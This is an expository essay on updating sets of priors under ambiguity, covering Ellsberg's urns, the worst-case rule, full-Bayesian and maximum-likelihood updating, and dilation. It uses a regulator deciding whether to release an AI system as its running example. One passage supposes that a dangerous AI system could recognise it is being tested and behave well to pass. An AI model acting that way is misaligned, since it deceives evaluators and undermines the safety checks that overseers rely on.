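# Updating sets of priors, dilation, and whether evidence reduces ambiguity about AI risk

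## Ambiguity, sets of priors and the worst-case rule

In decision theory, ambiguity is uncertainty in which the evidence does not determine a single probability. Under risk, by contrast, the probability is known, as in a bet on a fair coin. Whether a new and very capable AI system will cause a catastrophe after its release is ambiguous, since informed people give very different probabilities and there is no long record of comparable releases from which to estimate a frequency.

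A decision maker facing ambiguity can represent their beliefs with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. A cautious decision maker can then judge each option by whichever probability in the set makes that option look worst. For a technology that might be catastrophic, this tends to favour precaution, which here means withholding or restricting an AI system because the highest probability of catastrophe in the set is too high. The restriction can end if evidence from tests shrinks the set, but whether that happens depends on the kind of evidence and on how the decision maker revises the set.

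### Ellsberg's urns

The modern use of the word "ambiguity" comes from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) described situations in which reasonable people deliberately make choices that fit no assignment of probabilities. His best-known example is an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the player doesn't know. Someone draws one ball, and each of four bets pays 100 dollars if the ball is a winning colour for that bet.

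| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". Each choice looks sensible alone, because the player picks the bet with the known chance. But anyone who prefers red to black because they want the prize must think red more probable than black. Yellow wins in both bets of the second pair, so preferring "black or yellow" means thinking black more probable than red, and no single probability for black is consistent with both preferences.

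Ellsberg thought of ambiguity as a property of a person's information. He said it depends on, among other things, the "amount, type, reliability and 'unanimity' of information" (quoted in Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*). Reliability will matter a good deal when the information comes from a safety test.

Experimenters have found the same pattern among actuaries, managers and trade union leaders as well as students. In several of the experiments that Machina and Siniscalchi survey, people dislike ambiguity most when it concerns a small probability of a loss, and the dislike fades as the loss becomes more likely. If a catastrophe from AI is improbable, it falls where the aversion is strongest. But individuals differ a lot. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets. One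 asset had a known one-third chance of paying off, and the other two had unknown chances that added up to two thirds. On average, the aversion to ambiguity was mild. A model that puts special weight on the best and worst cases was the better fit for 42.9% of the subjects, and a model with a single fixed probability was the better fit for 44.8%.

None of this shows that Ellsberg's players choose well, and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa argued in 1961 that they do not. His argument assumes that someone with the typical preferences should also prefer a coin toss between the two favoured bets (red, and "black or yellow") to a coin toss between the two rejected ones (black, and "red or yellow"). Yet both tosses win with a probability of exactly one half, whatever is in the urn. The assumption is the weak point. One rejected bet does well precisely when the other does badly, so a coin toss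 between them cancels the ambiguity in both. A person who dislikes ambiguity can therefore be indifferent between the two tosses without giving up either of the original preferences.

### Sets of priors

A prior is a probability assignment that someone holds before the evidence arrives. A set of priors contains all the probability assignments that a decision maker does not rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a definite opinion, while the committee as a whole has only the collection of those opinions.

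An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any prior in the set gives it, and its upper probability is the largest. (With infinitely many priors, these are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound.) In Ellsberg's urn, black has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3, while for red both are 1/3. The upper probability of an event is always one minus the lower probability of its opposite, so "at most 10% likely to be dangerous" means the same as "at least 90% likely to be safe".

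Sets like this arise in ordinary scientific work. Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, reproduce twenty published probability distributions for how much the planet would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The distributions differ substantially, though all come from respectable modelling groups. A set can also arise when the probability of each event is known but the relationship between the events is not. Suppose an AI system does harm only if it has a dangerous disposition, which has a probability of 20%, and the monitoring fails, which has a probability of 5%. If the two are independent, the probability of harm is 1%. If nobody knows how they are related, it could be anything from 0 to 5%. It would be 5% if monitoring failed only on systems with a dangerous disposition, perhaps because such systems can defeat it, and 0 if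 monitoring failed only on harmless systems.

A range leaves out some of the information in the set of priors. Black and yellow each have a range of 0 to 2/3, but the ranges alone do not show that the two probabilities add up to 2/3 under every prior in the set. The width of a range also does not measure how much evidence there is. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two equally reliable witnesses disagree about a coin, one reporting that it favours heads and the other that it favours tails. Their reports add evidence, but there is still good reason for a wide range.

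### The worst-case rule

A set of priors does not yet tell anyone what to do. The best-known rule for acting on one comes from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that they published as an article in 1989, propose that a person who has too little information to form one prior considers a whole set and looks at the lowest expected utility that any of them gives. (Expected utility is the average of the values of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) Written out, the value of an option *f* is

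$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} \sum_{s} p(s)\, u(f(s))$$

where *C* is the set of priors, *s* runs over the possible states of the world, and *u*(*f*(*s*)) is the utility of what *f* yields in state *s*. The decision maker works this out for each option and takes the option with the highest result. The technical name is maxmin expected utility; "worst-case rule" is shorter.

If the prize is worth 1 and no prize is worth 0, the value of each bet on the urn is the lowest chance in its row of the table. Red gets 1/3 and black gets 0, while "red or yellow" gets 1/3 and "black or yellow" gets 2/3, which matches Ellsberg's preferences. The minimum can come from a different prior for each option. The player values the bet on black as if the urn held no black balls, and the bet on "red or yellow" as if all sixty unknown balls were black. A player can use this rule to choose without believing that the worst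 is true.

The worst-case rule is also about the worst prior, not the worst outcome. The worst outcome of nearly any bet is losing it, so a player who judged bets only by their worst outcomes would see no difference between the four bets. The two approaches give the same result only when the set is wide enough to include a prior that makes the worst outcome certain.

The case for the rule rests on a theorem. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms choose as if they followed the rule with some set of priors, and that anyone who follows the rule satisfies the axioms. Most of the list is familiar from the standard theory of expected utility, for instance that a person can rank any two options and does so consistently. Two axioms do the distinctive work:

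- *Certainty independence.* If a person prefers one option to another, mixing both in the same proportion with the same sure thing does not change the preference. The standard theory requires this for a mixture with any third option, including one that hedges.
- *Uncertainty aversion.* If a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. In the urn, the bets on black and on yellow each have a worst-case value of 0, but a coin toss between them wins with a probability of 1/3 whatever the sixty balls are.

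The theorem recovers the set of priors from a person's choices, but it does not guarantee that the set contains only the probabilities that the evidence leaves open. A timid person with good evidence might have the same set as a bold person with poor evidence. To ask whether evidence shrinks the set, we have to treat the set as a description of the evidence. Gilboa and Schmeidler allow such a reading, in which the set consists of the possible distributions in a statistical problem and the rule becomes the minimax criterion that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950.

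### A regulator who may release or hold an AI system

Suppose a regulator must either release an AI system or hold it back. Releasing a safe system is worth 1. Releasing a dangerous one costs 99. Holding the system is worth 0 whether it is safe or not. If *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, release has an expected value of

$$(1-p) \times 1 + p \times (-99) = 1 - 100p$$

so it pays only if *p* is below 1%. The figures are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

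The evidence only places *p* between 0.1% and 10%. Release is worth 0.9 at the bottom of this range and −9 at the top. A regulator who follows the worst-case rule compares −9 with 0 and withholds the system. She can release it only if the upper probability falls below 1%. The lower probability does not affect her decision, so evidence that reduced it from 0.1% to one in a million would make no difference.

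Less extreme rules need not be much more permissive. Ellsberg suggested weighting a best estimate by one's confidence in it and giving the remaining weight to the worst case. If the regulator's best estimate were 0.5%, well below the threshold, she would still need about 95% confidence in it before this rule favored release.

The standard objection is that the regulator should replace the set with one average prior and maximise expected utility in the usual way. If she gives the two ends of the range equal weight, the average is 5.05% and she holds the system; if she gives the 10% end a weight of less than one eleventh, she releases it. The standard reply is that her evidence gives her no basis for choosing the weights. Heal and Millner accept that the symmetry between the colours in Ellsberg's urns suggests natural weights, but they quote Schmeidler's remark that "Real life is not about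 balls and urns", and they object that an average treats an arbitrary judgement as if it were knowledge. The case for averaging still has some force, because the worst-case rule treats the 10% figure the same way whether it is a serious estimate or one the regulator could almost rule out. The decision therefore depends heavily on which priors are included in the set.

### What evidence would have to do

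For a single prior, the effect of evidence is a matter of arithmetic. The probability of danger *D* given evidence *E* is the probability of both together divided by the probability of *E*. Writing this down once for "dangerous" and once for "safe", and dividing one by the other, gives Bayes' rule in odds form:

$$\frac{p(D \mid E)}{p(\text{safe} \mid E)} = \frac{p(D)}{p(\text{safe})} \times \frac{p(E \mid D)}{p(E \mid \text{safe})}$$

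The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. A likelihood is the probability of the observed evidence under a given hypothesis, and the ratio is the likelihood for "dangerous" divided by the likelihood for "safe". The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

The highest probability in the regulator's range is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The threshold is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. To lower the 10% prior to the threshold, she needs a likelihood ratio of 1/11, meaning a test result eleven times as probable from a safe system as from a dangerous one. Weaker evidence would leave the updated probability above 1%.

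That calculation assumes the likelihoods are known, but ambiguity can concern either the hypothesis or the likelihoods. The regulator may be unsure how probable danger is, which is ambiguity about the hypothesis, while knowing quite well how often safe and dangerous systems pass her test. The same likelihood ratio then multiplies the odds under every prior in the set, so strong enough evidence of safety brings the 10% prior down along with the rest.

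She may instead be unsure how reliable the test is. A dangerous system might be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and behave well during the test. She can only give a range for how often that would happen. This ambiguity about the reliability of the evidence is harder to resolve. If she cannot rule out that dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones, she cannot rule out a likelihood ratio of 1, in which case a prior of 10% is still 10% after the system passes.

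So the question is whether evidence about an AI system lowers the upper probability of danger enough, and whether the answer depends on how the regulator updates her set of priors. She could keep every prior and revise each by Bayes' rule, which is full-Bayesian updating. Or she could keep only the priors that gave the observed evidence the highest probability and revise those, which is maximum-likelihood updating. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1991) defined this second rule and derived it from axioms in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*. The two rules can lead to different conclusions from the same test result. Under full-Bayesian updating, some evidence also widens the range of probabilities whichever way the test comes out, an effect known as dilation.

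## Updating every prior by Bayes' rule

Full-Bayesian updating keeps every prior in the set and revises each one by Bayes' rule. For a set of priors *C* and evidence *E*, the updated set is

$$C_E = \{\, p(\cdot \mid E) : p \in C \,\}$$

and a decision maker who follows the worst-case rule now values an option *f* at

$$V(f \mid E) = \min_{p \in C} \sum_{s \in E} \frac{p(s)}{p(E)}\, u(f(s))$$

This is the earlier formula, except that each prior now gives probability zero to the states that *E* rules out, and its remaining probabilities grow in proportion until they add up to one. Every prior must give *E* a positive probability, because otherwise the formula would divide by zero.

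Several people arrived at this rule separately. The computer scientists Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, which they first presented in 1990, defined the updated lower probability of an event as the lowest value that any of the updated priors gives it. For a broad class of sets they derived a formula that needs only lower and upper probabilities:

$$\underline{P}(A \mid E) = \frac{\underline{P}(A \cap E)}{\underline{P}(A \cap E) + \overline{P}(A^c \cap E)}$$

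Here the lower bar marks a lower probability, the upper bar marks an upper one, and *A<sup>c</sup>* is the event that *A* does not happen. They found that others had already published essentially the same formula, including the statistician Arthur Dempster in 1967, whose version was "lost in a welter of notation". Also in 1990, Wasserman and Kadane's *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities* gave an upper bound for the updated probability of an event when the prior can be any member of a set. Peter Walley called the rule the "generalized Bayes rule" in his 1991 book on imprecise probabilities. The decision theorist Jean-Yves Jaffray, who also proposed the rule, showed that the updated lower probabilities do not in general determine the updated set, so someone who keeps only the ranges after each piece of evidence may lose information.

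Fagin and Halpern's example is an old puzzle about three prisoners. One of them, chosen at random, will be pardoned, and the other two will die. Prisoner *a* asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die, and the jailer truthfully names *b*. If *c* has the pardon, the jailer had to name *b*. If *a* has it, the jailer could have named either *b* or *c*, and nobody knows how he chooses. Let α be the probability that he names *b* in that case. Then *a*'s chance of survival is α/(1 + α). This is still the original 1/3 if the jailer tosses a fair coin, but it can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on α. Full-Bayesian updating gives that whole range. Dempster's updating rule gives exactly 1/2, as if the jailer were certain to name *b* whenever he could.

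### Testing the AI system

The regulator from the previous section is in a better position than the prisoner if she knows how reliable her test is. Suppose every prior in her set assigns a 90% chance of passing to a safe system and a 10% chance to a dangerous one. A pass then divides the odds of danger by 9, and a failure multiplies them by 9.

| Evidence | Lowest odds of danger | Highest odds of danger | Range | Worst-case value of release |
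|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 1 to 9 | 0.1% to 10% | −9 |
| One pass | 1 to 8,991 | 1 to 81 | 0.011% to 1.22% | −0.22 |
| Two passes | 1 to 80,919 | 1 to 729 | 0.0012% to 0.14% | 0.86 |
| One failure | 1 to 111 | 1 to 1 | 0.89% to 50% | −49 |

One pass divides the odds by nine, but she needs a factor of eleven to release the system, so she holds it. A second pass lowers the upper probability to 0.14%, and she releases it.

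The second pass is as strong evidence as the first only if a dangerous system that passed the first test is no more likely than any other dangerous system to pass the second. Repeating the same test on a system that always gives the same answers would add no evidence.

A failure raises the upper probability to 50%, and the system would then need three passes in a row before she could release it. A pass and a failure, in either order, leave her with the range she started with.

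### Disagreement that does not shrink

Measured in percentage points, the range is 9.9 points wide at the start. It narrows to 1.2 points after a pass and widens to 49 after a failure. It would be natural to conclude that a pass brings the priors closer to agreement and a failure drives them apart, but in terms of odds neither happens. In every row of the table, the highest odds are 111 times the lowest. The likelihood ratio *L* is the same for every prior, so it cancels:

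$$\frac{O_{\text{high}} \times L}{O_{\text{low}} \times L} = \frac{O_{\text{high}}}{O_{\text{low}}} = \frac{1/9}{1/999} = 111$$

Tests of this kind will not change that figure, however many are run. The percentages converge after a run of passes because they are all close to zero, where even a large ratio between two percentages amounts to a small difference.

The disagreement can still affect decisions. After one failure, the probability of danger under the most optimistic prior is 0.89%, below the 1% threshold. Someone who held only that prior would release a system that had just failed its safety test, while someone with the most pessimistic prior would consider danger as likely as not. After two passes, the precaution ends even though the priors disagree as much as before, because the probability of danger is now below the threshold under every prior.

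The result also holds for more than two hypotheses. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (Wang, Evans and Nott, 2025) uses a density ratio class, a set of priors that limits how many times more probable one hypothesis can be than another. If every prior in the class is updated with the same likelihood, the updated set is also a density ratio class, and its limits are the old ones multiplied by the likelihood ratio. For any two hypotheses, the ratio of the highest odds to the lowest therefore stays the same.

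However, "dangerous" may cover several kinds of danger rather than one specific hypothesis, and the test may catch some kinds more often than others. In that case, two priors that disagree about which kind is likely will also disagree about how often a dangerous system passes. They then no longer share a likelihood, and the ratio of 111 can grow or shrink. Much of the older theory does not address this problem. Caprio, Sale and colleagues (2023), in *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities*, point out that Wasserman and Kadane's bound also assumes a precise likelihood.

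The wider range after a failure is not dilation. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) requires the updated range to contain the old one, and be wider, whichever result comes up. A pass does not do this to the regulator's range, and neither does a failure, since 0.89% to 50% leaves out the bottom of the old range. When the priors share a likelihood ratio, both ends of the range must move in the same direction, so the range cannot extend both ways at once. The prisoner's range can, because nobody knows the jailer's habits. Whichever name the prisoner hears, his chance of survival goes from exactly 1/3 to somewhere between 0 and 1/2.

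### An axiom for the rule

In *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (2002), the economist Cesaltina Pires argues for this updating rule from preferences. Pires assumes that the decision maker follows the worst-case rule both before and after the evidence, and that once *E* has happened she ignores what she would have received if it had not. A further axiom links the decision maker's preferences before the evidence to her preferences after it.

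Suppose an agent who knows *E* finds an option *f* exactly as good as a sure payoff *x*. Pires requires that, before the evidence arrives, she finds a composite option that gives her *f* if *E* happens and *x* otherwise exactly as good as *x*. The condition also works in reverse, so if she finds the composite exactly as good as *x* beforehand, she should find *f* exactly as good as *x* once she knows *E*. When every prior gives *E* a positive probability, the two versions are equivalent, because only one value of *x* makes the composite as good as *x*.

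The regulator's figures satisfy the axiom. After one pass, the worst-case value of releasing the system is −0.22, so *x* is −0.22. The composite is a plan to release the system if it passes and to accept a sure −0.22 if it fails. Under the 10% prior a pass has a probability of 82%, and the plan is worth

$$0.82 \times (-0.22) + 0.18 \times (-0.22) = -0.22$$

Under the 0.1% prior the plan is worth about 0.87, so −0.22 is its lowest value across the set of priors, and the plan is exactly as good as *x*. If she had dropped the 10% prior after the pass and kept only the 0.1% prior, she would have valued release at 0.99. That would have violated the axiom, because a plan to release after a pass and accept 0.99 after a failure is worth roughly 0 beforehand, when the set still includes the 10% prior.

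This works only if the payoff outside *E* is *x*. If *v<sub>p</sub>* is the value of *f* under prior *p* once she knows *E*, the composite is worth *x* + *p*(*E*)(*v<sub>p</sub>* − *x*) under that prior. The lowest of these values equals *x* exactly when the lowest *v<sub>p</sub>* equals *x*, however probable each prior makes *E*. With any other payoff outside *E*, the probability of *E* would affect which prior is the worst. Pires also proved the converse, which is harder. If every prior gives *E* a positive probability and the axiom holds, the updated set must consist of exactly the old priors, each revised by Bayes' rule.

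Pires's axiom is a weak form of dynamic consistency, the requirement that people carry out the plans they judged best. Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, splits that requirement into two directions, from later preferences to earlier ones and from earlier preferences to later ones. Pires's axiom is the first direction, restricted to the case in which the payoff outside the event is *x*. These limits make the axiom easy to accept, but they also allow a person to satisfy it and still depart from other plans.

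Walley justified the rule differently. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007), he showed that updating the whole set is, in a sense, the only coherent rule, where coherence means roughly that the bets a person accepts before and after the evidence fit together. The paper's own results are more mixed. In a game against a bookie who chooses the probabilities from the set, updating every prior gives the best worst-case guarantee if the bookie chooses after the observation, but not if he has to choose before it. A regulator who updates every prior is in effect guarding against an opponent who can choose the probabilities after the test result is in.

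### Priors that predicted badly

The main objection to the rule is that it takes no account of how well each prior predicted the evidence. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, describes an investor, Kate, who takes her set of priors from three economic forecasters. She then learns that the economy is not growing. One forecaster had given this a probability of 5/12, another 10/12 and the third 11/12. If Kate updates every prior, she gives the first forecaster as much standing as the third, although it would be reasonable to lose some confidence in him. (In this example it happens to make no difference. Once growth is off the table, the first two forecasters give the same probabilities for the remaining possibilities.)

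In *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021) treat updating every prior by Bayes' rule as "focusing". On their account, the rule only works out what the old assessments imply for the case at hand and does not revise the set of priors.

The objection is weaker than it may seem in the regulator's case. The 10% prior gave a pass a probability of 82%, and the 0.1% prior gave it 90%, so a pass is only weak evidence against the 10% prior. More passes would add little. Both priors give the system at least a 90% chance of being safe, and the same chance of passing if it is safe, so however long the run of passes, the 10% prior will have given it at least nine tenths of the probability that the 0.1% prior did. Failures separate the two priors much faster. After three in a row, the 10% prior will have given that record about 43 times the probability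 that the 0.1% prior did. The 0.1% prior is then the poor predictor, but dropping it would not change her decision, because it has no effect under the worst-case rule.

The objection is much stronger when the priors concern a whole class of systems. Suppose that 10% of such systems are dangerous under one prior and 0.1% under another, and that the first hundred all prove to be safe. The first prior assigned that record a probability of about 0.003%, and the second about 90%. Yet if the first prior treats 10% as a fixed frequency, it still assigns the next system a 10% chance of being dangerous, and full-Bayesian updating keeps that prior in the set.

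Pires concedes that the rule can look extreme, since it retains priors that gave very little probability to what happened. She replies that a decision maker cautious enough to use the worst-case rule would not reject a prior "unless he is sure that it cannot be the true probability measure", and an unlikely observation is not enough to make him sure. If a lottery with a million tickets was fair, the winning ticket had a one in a million chance of winning, whereas if someone rigged the lottery for that ticket, it was certain to win. People do not conclude from this alone that every lottery is rigged, because rigging was implausible to begin with. A set of priors does not include a judgement of how plausible each prior was, so the decision maker cannot weigh that plausibility against a prior's poor prediction.

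Another advantage of keeping every prior is that the order of the evidence does not matter. Kovach shows that if people discard priors whose predictions fall below some standard, early evidence can have a lasting influence on their later beliefs, because discarded priors do not come back. He compares rules ranging from full-Bayesian updating, which keeps every prior, to maximum-likelihood updating. Only full-Bayesian updating is sure to avoid this problem, but it also leaves the decision maker more averse to ambiguity than any of the other rules.

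Pires's reply seems right about a single surprising result, but it is much less convincing after the hundred safe systems. Evidence can never make anyone certain that a prior is false if that prior assigned the evidence a positive probability, however small. By her standard, the regulator would therefore have to keep the 10% prior even after a thousand safe systems.

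## Keeping only the priors that best predicted the evidence

Maximum-likelihood updating goes to the other extreme. The decision maker drops a prior as soon as another prior in the set gave the evidence a higher probability, however small the difference. For a set of priors *C* and evidence *E*, the priors that remain are

$$C^*(E) = \{\, p \in C : p(E) = \max_{q \in C} q(E) \,\}$$

She revises these by Bayes' rule and, as before, values each option by the worst of them. Often only one prior remains after a single observation, so the ambiguity disappears and the worst-case rule has no effect.

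This happens to the regulator. A prior that gives danger a probability of *p* gives a pass a probability of

$$0.9(1-p) + 0.1p = 0.9 - 0.8p$$

which is 89.92% for the 0.1% prior and 82% for the 10% prior. One pass therefore leaves only the 0.1% prior, which Bayes' rule lowers to 0.011%. Release is now worth 0.99, and she releases the system at once. Under full-Bayesian updating the same pass left an upper probability of 1.22%, and she held it. A failure has a probability of 0.1 + 0.8*p*, so it leaves only the 10% prior, which rises to 50%, and she holds the system.

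After the pass, the highest odds of danger fall from 1:9 to 1:8,991, a factor of 999. The test accounts for a factor of 9. Most of the reassurance comes from the updating rule, which contributes the other factor of 111 by discarding priors. That factor is the ratio between the highest and lowest odds she started with.

The order of the evidence can also change her decision. Suppose the system passes one test and fails another. If the pass comes first, only the 0.1% prior remains, the failure brings it back to 0.1%, and she releases the system. If the failure comes first, only the 10% prior remains, the pass brings it back to 10%, and she holds the system. If she waits for both results and updates on them together, every prior gives them the same probability (9%), so she drops none and holds the system. She can avoid this inconsistency by keeping a record of the original set and reapplying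 the rule to all the evidence after each result, which means a discarded prior can return.

### Dempster's rule

A version of the rule is older than its use with sets of priors. Arthur Dempster and later Glenn Shafer developed a theory that represents evidence by lower and upper probabilities. In that theory, the updated upper probability of an event *A* is

$$\overline{P}(A \mid E) = \frac{\overline{P}(A \cap E)}{\overline{P}(E)}$$

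Keeping only the priors that best predicted the evidence is Dempster-Shafer conditioning. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that it agrees with maximum-likelihood updating for decision makers whom both theories can describe. Dempster's rule gave the prisoner a chance of exactly 1/2 because it kept only the habit that made the jailer's answer most likely. When the reliability of the evidence is unknown, the rule likewise keeps only the reliability that made the result most likely.

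The two rules agree when a single prior gives the highest probability both to *E* and to *A* and *E* together. No prior in the regulator's set does this, because "dangerous and passes" is most probable under the 10% prior, at 1%, while "passes" is most probable under the 0.1% prior, at 89.92%. Dempster's formula divides the first probability by the second and gives 1.11%, which is a hundred times the maximum-likelihood answer and just high enough for her to hold the system. A regulator who knew only her lower and upper probabilities and used Dempster's formula would therefore decide differently from one who selected among the priors.

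### Judging an option by what might have happened instead

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from a kind of pessimism. They use composite options like those of Pires, except that a person receives the best possible outcome if *E* does not happen. They require her to rank options after *E* as she would have ranked the corresponding composites beforehand. On their interpretation, she is disappointed that *E* happened because she assumes that she would otherwise have had the best outcome.

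This kind of pessimism leads the regulator to her most optimistic prior if the outcome outside *E* is good enough. The worst prior is then the one that makes her most likely to miss that outcome, which is the prior that gave *E* the highest probability.

Cheng found that the argument fails for many sets of priors, because the best available outcome may not be good enough. The regulator's set is one of them. Suppose she plans to release the system if it passes and to receive an outcome worth *M* if it fails. Under a prior *p* this plan is worth

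$$0.9 + 0.1M + (0.8M - 10.8)\,p$$

The best outcome in her problem is a safe release, worth 1. With *M* = 1, the plan's value falls as *p* rises, so the 10% prior still gives the plan its lowest value. The 0.1% prior does so only when *M* is above 13.5.

Cheng's axiom therefore replaces the best outcome with a "sufficiently good" one, and how good it must be depends on the option and the evidence. Cheng proved that, if every prior gives the evidence a positive probability, people who follow the worst-case rule use maximum-likelihood updating exactly when they satisfy this axiom. Earlier proofs covered only a special class of sets of priors.

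The axiom also makes it clearer that the rule requires the regulator, after a pass, to judge release as if a failure would have brought her something worth more than thirteen safe releases. Nothing in her situation is worth that much. It is hard to see why she should reason this way, and Pires's condition is much easier to accept.

### Rules in between

A decision maker can also discard only the priors that predicted the evidence much worse than the best one did. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, use a rule of this kind to model how people learn. A prior stays in the set if

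$$p(E) \geq \alpha \max_{q \in C} q(E)$$

where α is a threshold between 0 and 1. At α = 1 this is maximum-likelihood updating, and at α = 0 it is full-Bayesian updating. Epstein and Schneider apply the threshold to the whole record of evidence, so the set can grow again after a surprising result.

The regulator's decision after one pass depends on where she puts the threshold:

| Threshold α | Priors she keeps | Upper probability after a pass | Worst-case value of release | Decision |
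|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% to 10% | 1.22% | −0.22 | Hold |
| 0.90 | 0.1% to 10% | 1.22% | −0.22 | Hold |
| 0.95 | 0.1% to 5.7% | 0.67% | 0.33 | Release |
| 1 | 0.1% only | 0.011% | 0.99 | Release |

The decision changes at a threshold of about 0.927, but her evidence gives her no reason to choose 0.95 over 0.90. At 0.95 she drops a prior of 6% because it gave a pass a probability of 85.2% when the best prior gave it 89.9%, and few people would call that a failed prediction. At 0.90 or below, no run of passes will ever remove the 10% prior, because it never predicts them that much worse than the best prior does. For a single system, the threshold either does nothing or discards priors for very weak reasons.

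This method works much better when the priors concern a whole class of systems. If 29 systems all prove safe, the 10% prior will have assigned that record less than a twentieth of the probability that the 0.1% prior did, so even a lenient threshold of 0.05 would remove the 10% prior.

Kovach's "partial Bayesian updating" lets the threshold vary with the evidence, so a person can use a low threshold for a source she finds unreliable and a high one for a source she trusts. The regulator could reasonably be quicker to drop priors when a long deployment record counts against them than when a single laboratory test does. The selection must be monotone, meaning that anyone who keeps one prior must also keep every prior that predicted the evidence better.

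A rule between the two extremes can lead to a preference that neither extreme produces. In one of Kovach's examples, a ball comes from an urn with red, blue and yellow balls, and the player learns that it isn't yellow. Full-Bayesian updating gives red a probability range of 25% to 75%, and maximum-likelihood updating gives it exactly 50%. Under both rules, a bet on red is as good as a bet on blue. But with a threshold of 1/2, the range for red is 30% to 75%, and the player strictly prefers red.

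Cheng's own proposal, "relative maximum likelihood", moves priors instead of removing them. The decision maker mixes every prior with those that predicted the evidence best, giving the latter a weight of α, and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$C_\alpha(E) = \alpha\, C^*(E) + (1-\alpha)\, C$$

When a single prior predicted best, the whole set shrinks towards it and keeps its shape. The regulator's highest prior becomes α × 0.1% + (1 − α) × 10%, where α is the weight on the best predictor. A weight of about 17% brings her highest prior below 8.3%, which is low enough for one pass to take it below the release threshold. A fairly small departure from full-Bayesian updating therefore again reverses her decision.

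Results in economic theory can be just as sensitive to which priors are kept. In a model Cheng examines, a sender who persuades a receiver with ambiguous signals does better than any sender could with unambiguous ones. That advantage depends on the receiver keeping every prior. If the receiver leans even slightly towards maximum likelihood, the scheme does worse than the best unambiguous one. Cheng then constructs a different scheme that works under both rules. In it, all the devices that might be producing the signals send each signal with the same overall probability, so the receiver never has a reason to drop a prior.

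*Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) replaces the single set with several nested sets, one for each level of confidence. The regulator might be very confident that the probability of danger is at most 10% and less confident that it is at most 1%, so the larger set goes with the higher confidence. Each set has its own threshold, a probability rather than a fraction of the maximum, and larger sets have lower thresholds. When evidence arrives, the decision maker removes from each set the priors that gave the evidence a probability below that set's threshold. She then drops any empty sets and applies Bayes' rule to the rest.

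Hill designed this rule for two situations that he thinks the other rules handle badly. One is complete ignorance, such as an investor's view of an entirely new drug whose cure rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Full-Bayesian updating leaves that range unchanged after an early trial. Maximum-likelihood updating picks a single figure, which is 100% if the only patient so far has recovered. Hill wants conclusions that depend on how much confidence the data justify. In his example, 75 cures among 100 patients support high confidence that a new patient's chance of a cure is at least 25%, but only limited confidence that it is at least 60%.

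The other situation is a surprise, such as a stock market crash to which an investor's one precise model gave almost no probability. Both standard rules keep the model because the set contains no other prior to compare it with. On Hill's account, the investor gives up the precise belief, in which he had little confidence, and falls back on a wider set. This seems to describe sensible behaviour correctly, but it requires many more judgements than a single threshold does. Hill infers these judgements from a person's choices, which can show how cautious the person is but not how cautious the evidence should make them.

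### Whether selection is reasonable

The case for selection is strongest when the priors come from rival experts or models, but even then strict maximum likelihood discards too many. Under that rule, Kovach's investor, Kate, would listen only to her third forecaster, although the second did nearly as well. A threshold of 0.8 would keep both and drop the first, which is roughly what a sensible client would do.

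The argument against keeping only the best-predicting priors is that one observation can remove every pessimistic prior. Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, shows how strange the result can be, using two urns with three balls each. Each urn contains one white ball, one black ball, and a third that may be either colour. A fair coin decided the third ball's colour in one urn, while nobody knows what decided it in the other. A player who follows the worst-case rule wants to bet on drawing a black ball. Her chance of winning is 1/2 with the coin urn. For the other urn, she allows every probability from 0 to 1 that the third ball is black, so her worst-case chance is 1/3, and she prefers the coin urn.

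Someone now draws a black ball from each urn and puts it back. In the coin urn, this raises the probability that the third ball is black from 1/2 to 2/3, so the chance of drawing black next is 5/9. For the other urn, the player uses a threshold of 4/5 and drops every prior that gave the third ball less than a 3/5 chance of being black. Bayes' rule moves the remaining priors to between 3/4 and 1, so the worst-case chance of drawing black next is 7/12, which is higher than 5/9. The player dislikes ambiguity and has seen the same evidence from both urns, yet she now prefers the urn she knows less about.

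The reversal happens because extreme priors make the best predictions when the evidence supports them. Heyen compares her with a second player who starts with a narrower range of 1/4 to 3/4 for the third ball. At first he is more willing than she is to bet on the ambiguous urn. After the black ball, his worst-case chance is 11/21, lower than her 7/12. All his priors lay inside her set before the draw, but some of his updated priors lie outside her updated set, which can't happen with full-Bayesian updating. A threshold below 3/4 would also prevent the reversal in this example, but Heyen proves that every threshold above zero allows a reversal for some urns and some run of draws.

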